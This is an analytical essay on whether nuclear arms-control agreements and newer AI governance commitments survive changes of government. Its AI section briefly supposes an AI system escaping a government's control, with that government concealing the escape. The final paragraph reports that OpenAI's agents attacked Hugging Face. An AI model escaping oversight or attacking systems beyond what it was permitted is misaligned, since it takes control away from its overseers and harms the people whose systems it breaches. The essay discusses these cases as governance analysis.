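SALT II survived without ratification because each government said it would keep to the limits as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed when he ran for president, yet he observed it for more than five years in office. In 1985 the navy took a missile submarine out of service to stay within the limits. Some of Reagan's advisers worried that without the limits, the Soviet Union could add warheads to its big missiles faster than the United States could respond.

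In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer keep to SALT II, citing Soviet violations. That November the air force equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, so the two countries had observed it, unratified, for longer than its full term.

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was a political commitment. North Korea shut down its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks later and were reluctant to pay. Oil often arrived late, and construction of the reactors fell years behind.

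George W. Bush's government took office in 2001 sceptical of the arrangement. In October 2002 American officials told North Korea that they knew it was secretly trying to enrich uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor. Officials under Clinton had already suspected the enrichment work, but they kept the freeze going while they tried to negotiate. Any president would have found it hard to keep supplying oil after discovering the enrichment work, but a government that valued the freeze more might have tried to save the plutonium half of the bargain, which had held for eight years.

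### North Korea's exit from the NPT

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It had first given notice in March 1993, during its dispute with the IAEA over the suspected waste stores, but suspended that notice one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that only that one day of the notice period remained. It also complained of American threats and accused the IAEA of serving Washington. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

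North Korea's own violations explain its withdrawal better than the threats it cited, because it had been hiding plutonium from inspectors since before 1993. The threats may still have been a real motive, since Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" a year earlier. The Security Council imposed no sanctions for the withdrawal itself and acted only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A country can therefore build up a civilian nuclear industry while it is a member of the treaty and then leave legally with most of what it needs for a weapon.

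No other member left the NPT in the two decades after North Korea withdrew. This fits the findings of *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which analysed departures from international organisations between 1815 and 2014. A single member's exit did not generally make an organisation more likely to collapse, but the risk rose with the share of members that left. The comparison is loose because the study counts only bodies with a permanent secretariat, and the NPT has none of its own. The NPT's members also had their own reason to stay, since most of them did not want their neighbours to have the bomb.

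### Four American withdrawals

In December 2001, President Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The change of government seems to explain the decision better than new technology does. The military was developing interceptors that the treaty would not have let it deploy across the country, but President Clinton had much the same technology in September 2000, when he put off the decision to deploy it, partly because tests had gone badly and Russia objected. Russia was also too weak to punish the withdrawal. Putin called it a mistake but signed SORT with Bush five months later.

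The Iran deal is the clearest case of a new government ending an agreement. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved. Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and, as president, withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. The other parties stayed, but their companies could not trade normally with Iran once American sanctions returned. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

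Trump withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it with the 9M729 missile. Obama's government had made the same accusation but stayed in, so the change of president probably affected the timing. China was also a factor, since it had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned ranges, and American officials said openly that they wanted to deploy their own in Asia. Still, leaving would have been much harder to defend if Russia had been complying, and NATO governments accepted the American finding that it was not.

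They did not support the withdrawal from Open Skies in the same way. Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia for years. European members made the same complaint as the United States but stayed, which suggests that the violation alone was not enough to make a member leave. The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, less than three weeks after Trump lost the election. Joe Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate but decided in 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left that December.

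Republican presidents signed the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, and later Republican presidents withdrew the United States from all three. A hawkish president's signature may help a treaty through the Senate, but later hawks did not feel bound by it.

### The last five years of New START

A new government can also save a treaty, as happened with New START. The treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2021, after ten years. Trump's officials had wanted a shorter extension and a freeze on all warheads, but had not reached agreement with Russia. Biden took office on 20 January and accepted the full five-year extension, which took effect two days before the deadline. The extension needed no US Senate vote because the treaty already provided for it.

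Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation without withdrawing, and blamed Western military support for Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2026). The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia stopped sharing data but said it would keep to the numerical limits, so the central part of a ratified treaty now depended on a political commitment. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* mentions an official American assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

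With the one extension used up, any further legal limits would have required a new treaty and 67 votes in a full Senate. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep observing the limits for a year, without verification. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators in 2010, told ABC News that this was a "handshake" between the presidents (*US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*). Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea but never formally replied.

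After New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, explained the US position. He said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL (2026). He also objected that New START left out Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons. Liang (2026) reports that China refused to join talks at this stage.

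Changes in great-power rivalry explain this better than the change of president. The war in Ukraine had already stopped the exchange of data while Biden was in office, and China's build-up worried both American parties. Trump's choice did matter for the informal limits, which he could have accepted without Senate approval. In February 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Six months later, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject at all.

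### How often states leave treaties

Helfer counted 1,547 departures from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. That is about one departure for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5%, had a member leave. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14% for those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War.

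These numbers vary a lot with the choice of treaties. A later dataset lists 572 departures against more than 74,000 ratifications up to 2010, or less than 1%. Helfer also left out treaties between two countries, which include the main American and Russian nuclear treaties, partly because the records were less complete. His count still shows that leaving a treaty is normal, though uncommon. The NPT, with one departure and about 190 members, has done well by either measure.

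The best evidence on the effect of new leaders comes from military alliances. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) collected data on changes of leadership from 1919 onwards and separated those in which the new leader relied on different groups in society from those in which the supporters stayed the same. A change of supporters made non-democracies more likely to break an alliance early, but had no such effect in democracies. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) extend the argument to foreign policy more widely. They think policy is steadier in democracies because leaders have to appeal to many groups and share power with other institutions.

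The American record in arms control fits this only partly. Between 1977 and 2021 the presidency changed party seven times, and only the new governments of 2001 and 2017 withdrew from an arms control treaty in force. The record is steadier than the recent withdrawals suggest, but those two governments ended American participation in three treaties. An alliance also has soldiers, bases and foreign partners that depend on it, whereas Kreps and colleagues observe that few organised groups in the United States work on arms control. A president who leaves a treaty with a rival therefore meets less resistance.

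### Whether ratified treaties last longer

People often say that ratified treaties last and political deals don't, and the average lengths support this. Six ratified treaties that no longer bind the United States (ABM, INF, START I, SORT, Open Skies and New START) lasted about 20 years on average. SALT II, the Agreed Framework and American participation in the Iran deal averaged about six years.

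But presidents tend to choose a political commitment when they lack the votes for a treaty. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the Iran deal, two short of the 60 needed. A treaty with the same content would have failed by a wide margin. The opposition that kept Obama from seeking ratification also helped elect a president who wanted to leave, so the deal's early end doesn't show how much longer it would have lasted if ratified.

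Senate support has not always determined whether a commitment lasted. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper cuts, by 87 to 4. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking Congress. START II never took effect, and Russia renounced it the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty became final. The Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999 and the United States still has not ratified it, yet the halt in American nuclear testing that began in 1992 lasted through the next five presidencies.

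The largest informal success came in 1991. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from the army and from navy ships. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps. They signed nothing and arranged no inspections, but the two countries removed thousands of weapons from service. Both leaders feared that the Soviet Union would break up with these weapons scattered across it, and neither military had much need for the weapons. American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised, and without inspections they could not settle the question.

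SALT II, the halt in testing and the weapons withdrawals of 1991 worked because each government preferred restraint to what it expected without it, and could reverse its policy if the other side reversed its own. Political commitments seem weakest in bargains like the Iran deal and the Agreed Framework, where one side gave up nuclear work in exchange for benefits that the other had to keep delivering for years, and that Congress or a new president could stop.

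Ratification did not stop a president from leaving a treaty, but it gave the other parties time. When Trump left the Iran deal, which was never ratified, the United States stopped taking part that day, although companies had 90 or 180 days to wind up their business. Russia had six months' warning before the ABM Treaty ended. Trump gave six months' notice in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. If the treaty had required a year's notice, Biden could have cancelled the withdrawal after taking office.

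## Whether AI commitments survive a change of government

The first American rules requiring companies to report to the government on frontier AI lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden issued them by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. No ratified treaty limits frontier AI, so governments have relied on weaker commitments, and most of the recent ones have not yet been through a change of government.

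| Commitment | Form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Order by one president | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political commitment by 28 countries and the EU | Still stands, but the US and Britain declined to sign a later statement in Paris |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political commitment | Neither government has renounced it |
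| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment | Agreed, without published rules |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Apparently unwritten | Only the American side has described it |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Company policy | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise by six companies | First deadline on 31 December |
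| EU AI Act, 2024 | Law | In force, with some duties postponed |

### The commitments Trump inherited

Biden's order on AI used a 1950 law about industrial mobilisation to make companies tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. Because Biden had issued the order without a vote in Congress, Trump could cancel it without one. Biden's officials had also drafted a regulation requiring regular reports, but they had not finished it when he left office. Trump's government kept the office they had set up to test AI models, though in June 2025 it removed the word "safety" from the office's name. The office continued to work with companies that volunteered their models.

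At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. About 60 countries signed a statement at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain, which had both changed government since Bletchley, declined. The change of government explains the American refusal fairly well, since Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against heavy regulation, but it is a weaker explanation for Britain's. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it took power, and its government objected that the Paris text was vague about global governance and national security. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States joined dozens of countries in another broad declaration with no specific binding commitments.

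Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, two months before leaving office, and they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment has outlasted Biden's presidency, probably because neither side gives up anything by keeping it, as neither is known to want a machine to make that decision. Congress put a similar principle into a defence law that December. Outsiders have no way to check whether either country complies.

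### From Washington to Shenzhen

Biden's officials met a Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The two sides never held a second round, so Trump's government had to start again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, mistakenly calls the talks of September 2026 the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify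 using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

American officials also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). But Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who led the preparatory talks, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

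Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentions this. A Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but it does not connect this with military operations. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the day of Bessent's interview but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

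The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the 2024 statement but is much less precise. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Unless somebody writes the understanding down before Trump's term ends in January 2029, the next president will have no text to keep or renounce, only Bessent's description of it. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

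### What the hotline and the naval agreement suggest

Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks (2026) that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. They are not arms control, because they do not limit how fast either country develops AI and include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan thinks they could still be useful, because neither country wants a machine's mistake to start a war. One of the article's examples is a false AI-generated intelligence report that is said to have nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

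Researchers at CNAS (2021) had already proposed such measures for military AI, including notifications about AI-enabled systems. They are easy to adopt because, as Lawfare notes, an American president doesn't need the approval of Congress for them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official cited in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wants the US–China dialogue to go further and lead to modest constraints on both countries' AI. The article considers this unrealistic for the next phase and warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

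Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it has lasted through every change of government since, including the end of the Soviet Union. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries added permanent centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Engineers have upgraded the equipment several times since the original teleprinters, but the agreement never depended on a particular technology or weapon. This is encouraging for an AI channel, because the agreement behind it would not need rewriting each time the models improve.

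The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for American and Soviet warships and aircraft that met at sea. For example, crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships and must signal their manoeuvres. The agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives six months' notice, so it continues under a new government by default. It also required naval officers from both sides to meet every year to review what had happened, and these meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had stalled SALT II.

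China's record with the United States is less reassuring. The two countries signed an agreement in 1998 to hold talks on maritime safety. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

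The US-China military maritime safety talks survived the change from Biden to Trump but had earlier stopped for twenty months over Taiwan. At the latest meeting, in Shanghai in November 2026, the two militaries reviewed their rules for encounters and set topics for 2027 (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). A quarrel between the two governments may threaten an AI channel more than an American election would, and could close it just when they need it. Similarly, in 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures.

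The naval agreement also had a practical advantage over the AI channel, because two captains both know when their ships have nearly collided. If an AI system escapes a government's control, that government may be the only one that knows, and reporting the escape would reveal both a weakness and how capable the system is.

### Company promises and the European law

A company can drop a promise faster than a government can leave a treaty. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it removed that commitment and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that a pause by one company would do little good if the others carried on. Anthropic still had the same leadership, so the reversal came from a change in the competition.

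The White House accord of September 2026 at least gives several competitors the same obligations. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) promised internal controls on their models, outside auditors and board committees to review compliance. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The committees will only "aim" to meet by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The accord has no legal force. Seven companies made voluntary promises to Biden in July 2023, and his successor still wanted a new accord.

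The European Union's AI Act has been more durable, though it has been amended. It took effect in August 2024, shortly after elections to the European Parliament, and a new European Commission took office that December. In November 2025 this Commission proposed postponing many of the duties, partly because companies complained of the burden and the technical standards weren't ready. The amendments, which came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. They also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Developers of the largest models remained subject to the duties that had started in August 2025.

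New leaders can still change course when a commitment is written into law, but they need the votes to do it. The Commission took about eight months to win over both the Parliament and the member states, while Trump cancelled Biden's executive order in an afternoon.

### Leaving MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed published plan for a binding AI agreement is a draft treaty from MIRI, an institute that campaigns for a halt to superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. The treaty would have no end date, but a state could leave on twelve months' notice, under the "extraordinary events" formula used in the ABM Treaty.

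Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft's demands during those twelve months have no close precedent in earlier treaties. The departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, or disable them permanently, under the other members' supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

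The terms are so harsh because waiting a year does little to restrain a country that still has its chips. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, a data centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours. But a superpower that left because it wanted advanced AI is unlikely to surrender the means of building it, and nobody could safely force it to. The terms are more credible against a small country. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger mechanism that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Neither government is likely to accept that while AI supports its armed forces.

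A notice period lets a new government cancel its predecessor's withdrawal from a treaty only if it takes office before the notice expires. A year's notice would have let Biden cancel the withdrawal from Open Skies, but Bush would still have been in office when notice on the ABM Treaty expired, as would Trump for the INF Treaty. With a year's notice, a president can give notice at any time in the first three years of a four-year term and still be in office when it expires.

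Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. The proposal assumes that a country outside the agreement might catch up, so members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months, and would not include a withdrawal clause at all if no outsider could catch up. MIRI's long notice period instead protects members from each other. Negotiators would have to decide whether outsiders or fellow members were the greater danger, and the answer could change during the talks.

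The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, shows how much the speed of a technology matters. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses the treaty to argue for talking to China but signing nothing. The treaty's members spent years planning their fleets around the limits, and then Japan withdrew. Finke considers the treaty a relative success. Japan had to give two years' notice, which it did in December 1934, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936. That gave the other navies time to order new ships, but two years is long enough for several generations of AI models. R Street's warning is a good argument against limits that leave one side unprepared, but it does not apply to a communication channel, which would leave both countries free to keep building.

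### Keeping the rules up to date

A new government can also weaken a treaty without leaving it. MIRI's draft requires every member of an executive council, initially just the United States and China, to agree to any amendment. This makes the treaty hard to relax, as intended, but it also lets either country block an amendment that would tighten it.

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after one four-year presidential term, 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model that needs 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research into better methods. A permanent technical body would also test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds needed changing. It could change definitions and procedures without a full amendment, subject to the council's veto. This follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes technical changes easier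 than amendments.

The case for standing bodies is that their staff keep working when governments lose interest. The CTBT's sensors operate even though the treaty has never taken effect, and the American office that tests AI models outlasted the executive order on AI that Trump revoked. But the new government could change the office's priorities by changing its name and leadership. An international body would be harder to redirect because it answers to several governments, but it could still lose money or access if one of its largest members turned against it.

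Review conferences let members update the rules regularly, and the NPT has survived several that ended without agreement. MIRI's draft calls for a review every three years. If efficiency triples each year, it would rise 27-fold between meetings. Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter. The yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement are a better model, with technical staff authorized to act between meetings.

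Finke would set a five-year term for the limits, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. None of the treaties Finke compared defines conditions for deciding that its purpose has been met. The nearest model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to study the ozone layer and led two years later to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts the limits before the research because AI moves faster. A fixed term would let a new government wait for the agreement to end instead of withdrawing, but Finke points out that companies expecting it to lapse would spend the last years preparing to race.

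### Laws and industries that protect an agreement

Domestic legislation can make it harder for a president to abandon a commitment. In 1992 Congress passed a law that stopped American nuclear tests for nine months, allowed a limited number until 1996, and then forbade them unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly. The law only partly explains the long halt in testing that followed, because later presidents had other reasons not to test and computer simulations reduced the need.

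A dangerous AI model is harder to define in law than a nuclear explosion. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to train a given model would have halved during the eight months it took the EU to amend its AI Act. The Act therefore lets the European Commission adjust the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without new legislation. Congress could give an American agency similar power, but a president who disliked the rules could then weaken them through the agency.

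Companies that would lose business without an agreement can defend it, and nuclear arms control has few such defenders in the United States. The best example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The American chemical industry expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Its trade association lobbied for the treaty, and in April 1997 a Republican Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. The industry made few products that the treaty banned, so it could support the rules without giving up much.

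Frontier AI companies would be giving up what they are trying to build. They might still support limits that applied to all their competitors, but their interests can change within months, as Anthropic's did. Businesses that earn money from compliance, such as audit firms and makers of monitoring equipment, would be steadier allies. The first could be the auditors that the accord's signatories have promised to hire by the end of December, although these auditors will depend on fees from the companies they check.

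## What scientists' warnings achieved, and what AI experts are attempting

Scientists have argued for nuclear arms control since before the first nuclear test. They advised governments in private, warned the public, and worked with colleagues on the other side of the Cold War. The joint work had the clearest results, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the political changes at the time. AI experts have so far relied mostly on public warnings.

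### Private advice to governments

Szilard's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, which helped start the American bomb programme, may be the most influential advice scientists ever gave a government. Towards the end of his life, Einstein called signing it his biggest regret, according to War on the Rocks. Scientists had much less success when they advised restraint.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report for Secretary of War Henry Stimson. They warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would need. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on an empty island. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, whose advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb. A few days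 later four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, told the committee that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard tried again in July with a petition that 70 scientists in Chicago signed. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Groves held the petition back until 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

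The scientists also disagreed among themselves, so an official who favoured using the bomb could cite plenty of experts. In a poll of 150 of them in Chicago that July, 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan before full use of the weapon, an option vague enough to cover an attack. Another 15% wanted the most militarily effective use, and the other 39% wanted a demonstration without an attack, or no use at all.

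Formal access did not guarantee influence either. In October 1949 the government's main committee of nuclear advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman approved the work in January 1950 after a seven-minute meeting, where he asked whether the Soviets could build one and was told they could. Advice had more effect when a president was already looking for a reason to act. Eisenhower wanted a limit on testing, and in 1958 his science advisers helped convince him that monitoring could verify a test ban. That led to the expert talks in Geneva the same summer.

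### Warnings to the public

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that he, Einstein and nine others had signed. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked governments to renounce war, but none did. Its call for scientists to meet had a lasting effect, because it led to the Pugwash conferences between Western and Soviet scientists.

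In January 1958, Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had signed the manifesto, brought the UN a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists from 44 countries. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, replied that fallout added very little to the radiation people already received from nature. Part of the dispute arose because some people looked at individual risk and others at total deaths. If fallout killed one person in 200,000, to take an invented figure, few individuals would have much reason to worry, but about 15,000 people would die in a world population of 2.9 billion. Biologists also did not know whether such small doses did any harm.

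A Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 and demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, but he refused to give them. The Nobel committee announced his Peace Prize on the day the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963. His petition was one part of a much larger campaign against fallout, so nobody can say how much it contributed to the treaty.

In late 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning cities could block the sun and freeze whole continents, an effect they called nuclear winter. Their model followed light and heat through a single column of air and left out winds, oceans and seasons. In its main case, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosive power, temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Sagan announced the findings in a popular magazine about two months before the paper appeared in *Science*,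 which annoyed colleagues who wanted to check the work first.

By 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used a three-dimensional model to estimate the cooling after a nuclear war. The cooling was much milder than in earlier estimates because the oceans provided warmth and rain washed out smoke. They compared the result to autumn rather than winter and thought human extinction extremely unlikely. More recent climate models have again produced severe cooling that lasts for years, but researchers still disagree about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

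Officials used the nuclear winter findings to support what they already believed. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing plans, including missile defences. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Soviet studies had been a great stimulus to him. This is direct testimony from a leader who cut his arsenal, but he gave it long afterwards and had strong economic reasons to make the cuts anyway.

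### Working with the other side

The first Pugwash conference, held in the Canadian village of that name in July 1957, brought together 22 participants from ten countries, including seven Americans, three Soviet scientists and one from China. None of them could commit their government to anything, so they could discuss ideas that diplomats would have had to reject. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations in each other's countries. Khrushchev offered to accept three stations that December, but the two governments still disagreed about inspections, so the idea did not produce a full test ban.

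The scientists' contacts probably mattered more in the argument over missile defence. At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that both countries should limit their defences. Most people at the time, including most Soviet scientists, thought defensive weapons were harmless. The Americans argued that an attacker can overwhelm a defence cheaply. In space, where there is no air to slow them, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. Suppose one side launches 100 warheads among 900 balloons, and the defender has 200 interceptors that never miss. If the defender can't tell the objects apart, it will destroy about 20 warheads, and 80 will get through. An enemy who fears the defence might work better than this will build more missiles, so both sides spend more without becoming safer.

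In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when President Johnson and his Defense Secretary made it to him. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. During those years American and Soviet scientists kept meeting, at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller study group, and several of the Soviet members advised their government.

Matthew Evangelista examined this episode in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews. He concluded that through such contacts Soviet leaders heard arguments their own military would not have given them. Emanuel Adler's 1992 article *The Emergence of Cooperation* starts from the American side and describes an *epistemic community*, a group of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists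 worked out a theory in which preventing a surprise attack mattered more than abolishing weapons. Several of them joined or advised Kennedy's government, and others took the theory to Moscow.

Evangelista and Adler can show that an idea passed from scientists to officials before a policy changed, but not that the policy would have stayed the same without the scientists. By 1972 the Soviet Union had other reasons to limit defences, since its own system around Moscow worked poorly and the United States had begun building a potentially better one. Leaders also choose their advisers, so a scientist may seem influential because the leader already agreed with him. And people who took part in the meetings had reason to remember them as important.

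The best evidence comes from 1986, when scientists arranged seismic monitoring that their governments had not managed to arrange. In May the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The first station was running by July, and two more followed. Evangelista credits the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, with getting the project past the Soviet military.

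The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests at the time. When it resumed them in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each explosion. The Americans' recordings of earthquakes and chemical blasts still helped seismologists adjust estimates of Soviet tests for the local rock. The project did not stop American testing, but it showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners run instruments near one of its most secret sites, two years before the two governments held their Joint Verification Experiment.

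Evangelista thinks a country's political system affects how much scientists can achieve. In the Soviet Union, a scientist who had the leader's attention could change policy quickly, and one without it could do very little. American scientists had many more ways to reach people in government, but so did their opponents.

### From the extinction statement to "Pacing the Frontier"

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, Amodei, and two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it.

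The statements of 2026 are more specific. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown, but did not yet ask for one. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed at first (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and named OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signers' two best-known employers also endorsed the letter.

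The letter came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

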